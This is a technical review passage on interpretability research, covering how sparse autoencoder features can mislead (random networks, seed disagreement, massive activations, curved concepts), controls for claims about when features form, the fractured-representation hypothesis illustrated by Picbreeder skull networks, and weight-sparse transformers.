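### Readable features in untrained networks

A dictionary has too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually use a language model instead. The model reads passages on which a feature is active, writes an explanation of the feature, and then uses that explanation to predict where else the feature is active. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score.

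Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores can tell a trained network from a random one. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network, the network at step 0, and copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. As a control, they also fed the trained network random noise in place of words.

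In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The overlap probably occurs because even a random network responds consistently to a repeated word, which is enough to produce a readable single-word feature. The noise control removes this consistency by giving each word a new random vector every time it occurs.

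A convincing explanation of a feature at an early checkpoint is no evidence that training produced the feature. Repeating the whole analysis at step 0 controls for this. A crosscoder that includes step 0 already makes this comparison, so the objection does not apply to the features that Ge and colleagues classed as emergent.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between autoencoder features in trained and random networks. Each feature's activity spread over a wider range of words from layer to layer in the trained models, while the spread stayed low in the random ones. Concept-level features are therefore better evidence of learning than single-word features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in the raw dimensions of the activations without an autoencoder, found an even clearer difference. None of its 175 candidates passed its threshold in two random models,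 and 11 did in a third. An open-ended search yielded one feature in 600 attempts, and the words that activated it had nothing in common.

### Good scores with the wrong features

Reconstruction scores can also mislead, because an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data while missing most of the underlying features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most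 frequent.

A rare feature can be present in a model but missing from the dictionary learned from it. If the feature appears only in a later checkpoint's dictionary, the model may already have had it at earlier checkpoints.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. The usual scores therefore barely distinguish the two, but this does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because one of the constraints still allowed some real learning. It required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, and such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful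 direction perpendicular to that start.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's random starting weights depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

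Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Shared features had better explanations on average, but many unmatched features had good explanations too, so reading the explanations is not enough to tell them apart.

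If a researcher mistook the two Pythia dictionaries for dictionaries from two checkpoints, 58% of the features in the second would seem new, although the model had not changed. The error is worst for rates. If 58% of features seem new in every comparison, however far apart the checkpoints, an interval of 1,000 steps appears to produce new features 20 times as fast as an interval of 20,000 steps. Stecher and colleagues inferred their early burst of new features from a rate of this kind, so the size of the burst depends on how often their matching misses an old feature. Training a second autoencoder with a different seed at each checkpoint would show how much dictionaries disagree when the model is the same, and only turnover beyond that baseline counts as a change in the model.

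A dictionary can reconstruct activations well before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on small amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Their reconstruction was often close to the reference's, but in one design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with three seeds, and all of them reconstructed the activations well, but this does not establish that they learned the same features.

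The continuity between SAE-Track's autoencoders makes a feature easier to follow, but it is not independent evidence for the feature, because a different seed at the first checkpoint could have produced a different set of features to follow.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement between seeds does less damage than these figures suggest. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. (Paulo and Belrose's lower figures partly reflect a stricter test, since they compared encoders as well as decoders.) The unstable features were mostly about spelling. 39% of their explanations used the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

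The researchers then removed features and measured the damage. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. When they repeated the stability test on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many had high interpretability scores. Stability can therefore help distinguish trained networks from random ones when interpretability scores cannot.

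Unstable features from one run occupy nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they are not pure noise. Each run seems to divide a shared region in its own way. In a synthetic test with 20 known features confined to a single plane, the autoencoders found the plane more reliably than the individual features. For features like these, it makes more sense to measure when the region forms than when any one direction in it does. More training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. It levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

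### Agreement that comes from sharing a dictionary

He and colleagues chose a crosscoder for their study of the readout because matching separate dictionaries is error-prone. But using a shared dictionary can itself create misleading agreement.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested shared dictionaries for four different language models and showed that much of the agreement between models under an earlier design, SPARC, came from selecting their features jointly. SPARC selects the active features using all four models' activations together, and feature strengths measured this way were closely matched across the models. When features were selected separately for each model, SPARC lost its lead over the paper's new method, and the variance it explained in one model, Gemma 3, fell from 63% to 25%.

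A crosscoder for checkpoints also computes each feature's strength from all the checkpoints together, so information from step 143,000 can help activate a feature that the model at step 512 does not yet have. Ge and colleagues' linear probes help check for this because each probe predicted a feature's activity from one checkpoint alone. Ognev and colleagues went further by selecting the features using a single, randomly chosen model half the time during training, a method that should also work for checkpoints.

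### A few very large activations

Some activations in a language model are enormous at a few positions in a text, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers lay along a single direction.

An autoencoder can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is the first axis of a two-dimensional space and the activation is (10, 0). One feature along the axis with strength 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, do too, because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK autoencoder limits only the number of active features, so both solutions are equally good if the limit allows two, and different seeds find different ones.

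The cancellation also makes ablation results misleading. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, 3.75), where the 3.75 is a false signal that the removed feature had cancelled. This worsens the model's predictions, so the removed feature looks important. In the five worst-affected models, which include three from the Pythia family, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

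This seems to contradict the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features matter more. Both findings can be true, since the misleading features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability. But researchers usually study the top of the ranking, where the misleading features are concentrated.

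The large direction inflates reconstruction scores as well. If *w* is its share of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

An autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this direction. The same formula can produce a false trend over training. Suppose an autoencoder always misses 30% of the variance outside this direction while *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The total unexplained share falls from 15% to 0.3%, so the features seem to become much easier to capture even though they have not changed.

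Ge and colleagues found the turn near step 1,000 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In the fully trained models, the direction accounts for 93% and 96% of the middle-layer variance, respectively. It is an open question how much of the variance the direction accounts for at early checkpoints, and whether it affects crosscoders.

Delisle and Tan corrected for this by removing the direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A penalty on feature strengths also worked, raising the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. In the example above, the single feature uses 10 units of strength and the pair uses 12.5, so the penalty favours the single feature. But across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features recurred even after the correction, so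 most seed dependence has other causes.

### Curved concepts and split features

Some concepts have a shape that no single direction can capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours on curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*. Gradually moving the activations from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour.

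A feature manifold, such as a circle, can take up many dictionary entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added entries, because the extra entries reduced the sparsity penalty. Four directions at right angles can rebuild any point on a circle of radius 1, but rebuilding a point halfway between two of them takes a strength of 0.71 on each, for a penalty of 1.41λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. With eight evenly spaced directions, the highest penalty is 1.08λ, and with 24 it is 1.01λ. Each entry ends up covering one arc of the circle.

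Michaud and colleagues then simulated a dictionary with 100 million entries, in which the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and all the others were ordinary directions. The dictionary represented only 3 million features, because nearly all its entries went to the manifold. Nobody knows whether real autoencoders behave this way. When the points were allowed to vary in distance from the centre too, a few entries were enough to represent the manifold, and the problem disappeared.

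A sparse-feature reading can mislead about timing by making one gradual change look like the formation of many separate features. If a circle grows during training, each extra dictionary entry reduces the penalty by more, so entries for Monday, Tuesday and the other days may appear one after another in the dictionaries for successive checkpoints. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of entries that tend to be active together, or that systematically are not, and treating each group as the unit. Curved concepts may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle.

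*Feature splitting* has a similar effect on ordinary concepts. A larger dictionary may replace one general feature with several narrower ones. Paulo and Belrose describe a related problem, *absorption*, in which a feature for words beginning with L is inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. If the "lion" feature appears only in a later checkpoint's dictionary, the general feature seems to have lost part of its meaning. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption. Repeating the analysis with a different dictionary size is a better check. If the checkpoint at which a feature first appears changes with dictionary size, that timing reflects the dictionary rather than the model.

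### Isolating a concept and controlling it

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that isolate a concept also let researchers change it without changing other concepts. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

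The autoencoders isolated concepts well, in that most features helped predict only one of the four. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

For the second test, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how all the concepts changed, and calculated

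selectivity = effect on the intended concept / total effect on the other concepts

In Pythia-70M, when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences, the average selectivity was 0.29 for ReLU autoencoders and 0.84 for TopK autoencoders. The denominator sums several side effects, so a value below 1 does not mean that any single side effect was larger than the intended effect. Still, features that had looked specific to one concept clearly changed other concepts too.

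Correlation is weaker evidence than control because it concerns only when a feature is active, while control also depends on what later layers do with its direction. Suppose positive sentiment has the direction (1, 0) and science has the direction (0.6, 0.8). From the activations h₁ and h₂, an encoder can calculate the strength of each exactly:

science = h₂ / 0.8

sentiment = h₁ − 0.75h₂

Although each reading is perfectly specific, adding one unit of science also adds 0.6 units of apparent sentiment if a later layer uses h₁ alone as its signal for sentiment. The feature that best detects a concept may also have little influence on the output. Arad and colleagues, cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it.

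In a further experiment, Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, and the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The side effects therefore occurred because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because the features interfered with each other. This means researchers cannot establish independent control by showing that two features do not interact.

The sentences were simple, there were only four concepts, and pushing to five times the normal maximum may take a model well outside its usual range. Some features also scored above 1, so selective control is possible for some concepts. But the results limit what ablation can prove. Ge and colleagues' ablations are good evidence that the model uses certain features for subject–verb agreement. Showing that the model can use them separately from everything else also requires measuring the effect on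 unrelated abilities.

### Minimum controls for a claim about formation

Suppose a researcher claims that a feature for plural nouns formed between steps 512 and 2,000 of a Pythia run. The claim needs at least these controls:

- Repeat the analysis at step 0. The feature should be absent from the untrained network, or much weaker there.
- Train the dictionary again with at least two other seeds. The feature should return with about the same date. If only the region around it returns, the claim should be about the region.
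- Check every checkpoint for a single dominant direction. If there is one, remove it before training the dictionary and report the reconstruction error for the remaining variance.
- Change the size of the dictionary and look for entries that work as a group. Neither should move the date.
- Fit a probe for plural nouns at each checkpoint separately, using labels that do not come from the dictionary. If the probe already succeeds at step 512, the dictionary probably missed an existing feature.
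- Change the feature at checkpoints before and after the supposed date, and measure the effect on unrelated concepts as well as on plurals. Changing random features that are active equally often gives a baseline.

A claim about features in general, such as the turn near step 1,000, needs less evidence than a claim about a single feature. Individual features don't have to recur with every seed, as long as the overall distribution of the dates when features appear does. More features must also seem to appear between checkpoints than between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint.

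## Why low training loss does not guarantee disentangled features

Passing all of these controls shows that the network learned the feature, but not that it represents the concept only once or keeps it separate from other concepts. Low training loss does not show this either, because many internal arrangements give the same outputs.

### Different factors behind the same data

Suppose a dataset consists of pictures of a disc, and two independent factors determine each picture: z₁ sets the disc's position and z₂ its size. Both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is

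p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane around the origin leaves it unchanged. A rotation of 45° gives two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and Gaussian. A model that samples u₁ and u₂, converts them to z₁ and z₂ and then draws the disc produces each picture as often as a model that samples z₁ and z₂ directly. Yet raising u₁ alone moves and enlarges the disc. Someone who has only the pictures cannot tell which pair of factors is the real one, and a loss that measures fit to the pictures is the same for both.

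Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabeled data alone cannot identify two or more independent factors that have a probability density. One can stretch each non-Gaussian factor into a Gaussian, rotate the factors together, and reverse the stretching. Different rotations give infinitely many alternative sets of factors that fit the data equally well, in which every new factor depends on all the original ones. Unsupervised disentanglement, which tries to separate factors without labels, is therefore impossible without assumptions about the model or the data, though it can work when those assumptions are right.

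A fixed rotation matters little if a disentangled representation needs only one direction per factor, since (u₁ − u₂)/√2 still gives the disc's position. But the angle of rotation can vary with distance from the origin, for example 90° at distance 1 and 180° at distance 2. Each ring of points then turns by its own angle, and the distribution again stays the same. A disc with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 now has the code (0, 1), while one with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 has the code (−2, 0). Position no longer has a fixed direction, so no linear probe can recover it exactly, although the model fits the pictures as well as before.

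### What labels and sparsity add

Labels can rule out this kind of twisting. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, build on a theorem about classifiers that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. Let *g* be the process that turns a list of factors, *z*, into an input, and let *f* be the part of the network that turns the input into the last activations before the class scores. If the theorem's assumptions hold, then

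f(g(z)) = Az

for some fixed table of numbers *A*. Each factor then has its own direction in these activations, however complicated *g* and *f* are. This requires four things:

- The factors lie on the surface of a sphere, where those of each class cluster together.
- Different factors always give different inputs, and every factor matters for the classification.
- The activations have exactly as many dimensions as there are factors.
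- Training reaches the lowest possible loss for any continuous *f* with a linear classifier on top.

Low loss is thus only one of several conditions, and it must be the lowest loss possible. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the third condition fails in networks with superposition. They also note that some factors, such as an object's pose, can loop back on themselves and do not fit a flat space. The theorem covers only the last activations, not how the earlier layers produce them.

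Klindt and colleagues offer some evidence that real networks come close to this linear pattern. In a vision model, they added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. Ten examples showed the same effect in the activations but not in the raw pixels. But simple addition can't fully describe how networks represent combinations, because it would give "a blue triangle and a red square" the same representation as "a red triangle and a blue square".

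Even when the theorem holds, *A* can mix the factors, so someone still has to find the right directions. Sparsity helps with this. Suppose each of two factors is zero 90% of the time. Both are then zero on 81% of inputs, exactly one is active on 18%, and both are active on 1%. Nearly all the points other than the origin therefore lie on the two axes. A 45° rotation moves the point (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41), which raises the sum of the absolute values from 2 to 2.83. A method that minimises this sum will therefore select the original axes. With Gaussian factors, the average sum is the same for every rotation, so minimising it cannot identify the original axes.

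The same idea works when there are more features than dimensions. If at most *K* of *N* features are active at once, a layer with *M* dimensions can hold enough information to recover them when

M > C × K log(N/K)

where *C* is a constant. With a million features and 50 active at once, K log(N/K) is about 500, so a layer needs far fewer dimensions than there are features. In practice, researchers also have to learn the directions. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the simple encoder of a sparse autoencoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and suggest this as one reason why dictionaries differ between seeds.

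The impossibility result still applies to sparse feature learning, because sparsity is itself an assumption about the data. If a network's real factors are often active together, the sparsest description may not match them. A sparse autoencoder also searches for directions only after the network is trained, so it does not make the network use a concept in one place rather than several.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

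The theory shows that a network with low loss can still have a poor internal arrangement, but it doesn't show how often training leads to one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues that fitting data systematically produces such arrangements, but offers no experiments. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks small enough to inspect completely.

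Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and gives the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's behaviour on all its inputs. Colouring each pixel by a hidden neuron's activation gives a similar map of that neuron. The neurons use a mixture of functions suited to regular patterns, such as sine waves for repetition and bell curves for symmetry.

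The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to breed further. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull, though nobody had set a target.

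Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels, the trained network's picture looked identical to the original. Gradient descent could have reached the evolved network's weights, but it reached very different ones.

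In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct neuron maps. The copy's maps are irregular, with fine detail that has little to do with a skull. Left–right symmetry appears only in the copy's final output.

The researchers also ran *weight sweeps*, gradually changing one weight and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained copy, sweeps distorted the whole picture. The butterfly and apple networks showed the same contrast. One weight in the evolved apple network only swung the stem from side to side, while a weight in the trained copy that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

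Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation* (FER). A representation is fractured if one concept is split into redundant pieces, and entangled if concepts that should be independent affect each other. The evolved networks come close to the opposite, a *unified factored representation* (UFR).

Networks with different internal representations can have the same loss. As a simpler example, suppose a network has to draw eyes at horizontal positions −0.5 and 0.5. It could calculate the distance from the middle, |x|, and draw an eye wherever this distance is 0.5. Changing that one value to 0.6 would move both eyes outwards. Another network could store −0.5 and 0.5 as two unrelated weights. Both networks draw the eyes perfectly, so their loss is the same, but changing one of these weights in the second network moves only one eye. If the same weight also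 changed the jaw, the representation would be entangled as well as fractured.

The FER hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce this kind of organisation, including in large models. Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent itself. They expect other methods that pursue a single objective to produce FER too, and think that using gradient descent differently might avoid it.

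### How far the skull comparison goes

One objection is that the copy might be just as well organised as the original, but along directions that do not line up with its neurons. To test this, Kumar and colleagues first replaced the neurons in each layer with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The maps looked slightly more orderly but were still far less regular than those of the evolved network. They then swept groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, while the copy's pictures still lost their structure.

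The second test is good evidence that the copy is not just a rotated version of an equally good network, because if it were, random changes should do about as little damage in both. But a few specific directions could still control the mouth or the eyes separately. Principal components need not match meaningful factors, and a random direction is unlikely to match one. Saha and colleagues found their hidden task directions only by searching for them explicitly. A similar search in the skull copy would be a stronger test.

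Another concern is the choice of examples. Kumar and colleagues picked sweeps that showed each network at its best but were still typical of most of its sweeps, and they published the full set so others can check. But they judged the sweeps by eye and did not report how many preserved the skull.

The weight sweeps also favour Picbreeder for a reason unrelated to the choice of examples. Each new generation came from random changes to the parents, so a network whose changed versions produced coherent pictures was more likely to have offspring that people wanted to keep breeding. A weight sweep measures nearly the same property, which the copy's training loss did not reward. The result is still interesting because this property may well help a network learn new things, but the difference is less surprising than it would be between two networks that differed only in how they reached the same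 picture.

The task is also very unusual because the training data contained every pixel of one picture. The copy therefore had no new inputs to fail on and no other skulls to learn from that skulls are usually symmetric. Networks trained on many pictures can do better. Kumar and colleagues mention image generators where changing the input or activations in certain directions produces meaningful changes, although those studies did not sweep the weights.

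The paper makes larger claims about generalization, creativity and learning, but the sweeps don't test any of these directly. One could test learning by training both skull networks to draw a second skull with an open jaw and counting the steps each needs. Sheppard and colleagues cite later work by Lehman and Stanley (2026) among the evidence that Picbreeder networks adapt well and suit continual learning, where a network must learn new things without losing old ones.

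### Learning order and other explanations

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and a simple face came next. Later pictures inherited both. Gradient descent optimized for the skull from the start and learned its two halves separately, and merging them afterwards would probably be much harder.

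They suggest that something similar may happen in language models, which learn arithmetic and calculus from the same stream of text. Calculus requires some arithmetic, and if the model's general arithmetic is still poor, training may favour separate shortcuts that work only for calculus.

But Picbreeder differed from gradient descent in many other ways. Its networks started small and grew, people chose the parents, and there was no target. Kumar and colleagues cite Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed Picbreeder image. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the algorithm alone does not explain the tidy structure, though a larger network is only indirect evidence of fracture.

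*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which shares an author with the original study, replaced the human breeders with AI models that can interpret images. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. Changing its weights altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left it looking like a skull, but no weight opened the mouth or closed an eye. Open-ended breeding therefore seems to avoid some of the fracture without human judgement, but one network is not enough to tell whether human taste prevents the rest.

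*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient descent can also partly produce disentangled features. The researchers kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave the other weights new random values and retrained it. Some of its hidden neurons developed symmetric maps, although the result was fragile and never matched the original. Because the breeding process had produced the wiring, this experiment alone does not show that the path to a trained network is unimportant.

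Their second experiment avoids this problem. They trained a dense network directly on the picture, then repeatedly looked for pairs of neurons with nearly identical maps, removed one from each pair and retrained the rest. In one example, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearer and more symmetric. They never trained this network on the skull's ancestors, so changing the learning order cannot be the only way to reduce fracture. Pruning apparently removed redundancy that had caused some of the disorder in the dense network.

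To measure this, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the fraction of weights that pass. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, even with the same number of weights. Removing similar neurons gave scores above 0. The skull's score started at 0.05 and improved with better training algorithms. The score also peaked at a different network depth for each picture and fell quickly when the researchers added or removed layers.

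The score makes comparisons less dependent on selected examples, but it measures robustness more than disentanglement. A weight passes if changing it has no effect on the picture, or if it changes the eyes and the jaw together but the result is still a skull. A better score would also measure whether each change affects only one part of the picture.

### From the skull to language models

No single picture can show a language model's complete behaviour, so Kumar and colleagues looked for tasks that need the same skill in different contexts. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o, tested in April 2025, could replace numbers at given positions in a list but not words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

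These examples are suggestive, but they come from very few trials, and newer models have replaced both systems. GPT-4 already solved the animal problem. Different success rates also do not prove that a model has separate mechanisms. It could use one mechanism to replace items in a list and still fail on words because its tendency to produce grammatical sentences interferes, as some of GPT-4o's wrong answers suggest. Such interference would be evidence of entanglement but not of fracture.

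The skull copy gives the correct output for every input even though its internal representation is fractured, so a model that passes every behavioural test could still be fractured too. If failures count as evidence for the hypothesis but successes do not count against it, behaviour alone can never refute it, and researchers have to examine the model's internal mechanisms.

Some evidence of fracture comes from inside trained models. Kumar and colleagues cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), which analyses a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. One of the model's rules applies only when a player has just taken a particular square and two neighbouring squares are occupied, whereas the rules of the game apply everywhere on the board. Kumar and colleagues also cite work in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules for particular ranges of numbers.

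But ordinary gradient descent can also unify the separate pieces of a concept. In the later BLOOM checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues studied, languages came to share more of their agreement features while accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the claim that performance does not show how unified a representation is.

Sheppard and colleagues reach a similarly mixed conclusion about recent models. The smooth curves that represent days of the week and colours suggest that language models represent some subjects well. But Sheppard and colleagues also cite Dong and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data is scarce. This is plausible, and one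 could test it by training models on text that differs only in how much of it covers one subject.

### Describing a representation and judging it

Much of the current debate is about whether people can understand a network's parts, a separate question from whether those parts are well organised. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers believed. He returned to InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of those neurons were interpretable. He presents his claim as a working hypothesis and extends it to large language models.

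According to newsroomamerica.com (2026), a news site, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction would therefore involve many more neurons in the larger model.

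Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons do not rule out fracture. In the network that stores the positions of two eyes separately, both weights are easy to understand, but the representation is fractured because there are two of them. Sheppard and colleagues point out that a representation can be hard to interpret either because it is a jumble of shortcuts or because it is good but unfamiliar. Researchers who assume that low loss implies a good representation will tend to blame their tools in both cases.

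Even a complete description of a network may not settle whether its internal organisation is good. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed performs the same kind of calculation at five frequencies. The network needs all five to distinguish right answers reliably from near misses, so the repetition is useful, even though it might look like one concept split into five redundant pieces. Judging the repetition requires knowing what the parts do for the network and, ideally, comparing the network with another that has the same outputs. Picbreeder provides such a comparison for the skull. We know of no alternative to a large language model that has the same behaviour and a better internal organisation.

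Examining the finished network also does not show how to train a better one. The maps of the skull copy show that it draws the two halves separately, but they do not show whether the remedy is a different order of learning, different wiring, pruning or more examples. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns the symmetry they share. To test learning order, one could use gradient descent to train one network on the skull's ancestors in sequence and another on the same pictures in random order, with the skull last. If only the first developed symmetric neurons, that would show that order matters even without breeding. Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out the best order for all of a language model's training data by hand, so researchers would still need a way to find a good order automatically.

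## Training constraints that produce sparse or modular networks

Researchers can restrict the network itself instead of searching for a better order of training examples. They decide before training that it should have few connections, short connections or separate groups of neurons. Some restrictions are hard rules that always hold. Others are penalties in the loss, which allow an unwanted connection if it improves performance enough. A penalty feeds a measurement back into training, but researchers set the measure and the goal beforehand, unlike with a learned auxiliary loss.

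### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. They used the method that Barez and colleagues describe, which sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The idea comes from research on superposition. If a neuron can connect to only a few others, it is harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

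The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A *node* is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

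The method for finding the circuit gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average value on ordinary code. Gradient descent sets the switches to minimise both the task loss and the size of the circuit. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

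The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. Part of this difference comes from counting edges, which would favour the sparse model even if both circuits had the same number of nodes. If a circuit keeps ten neurons that feed ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a handful.

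The circuits themselves are more convincing than the ratio. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. Removing these nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

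Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, which did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not taken apart, failed in the same way.

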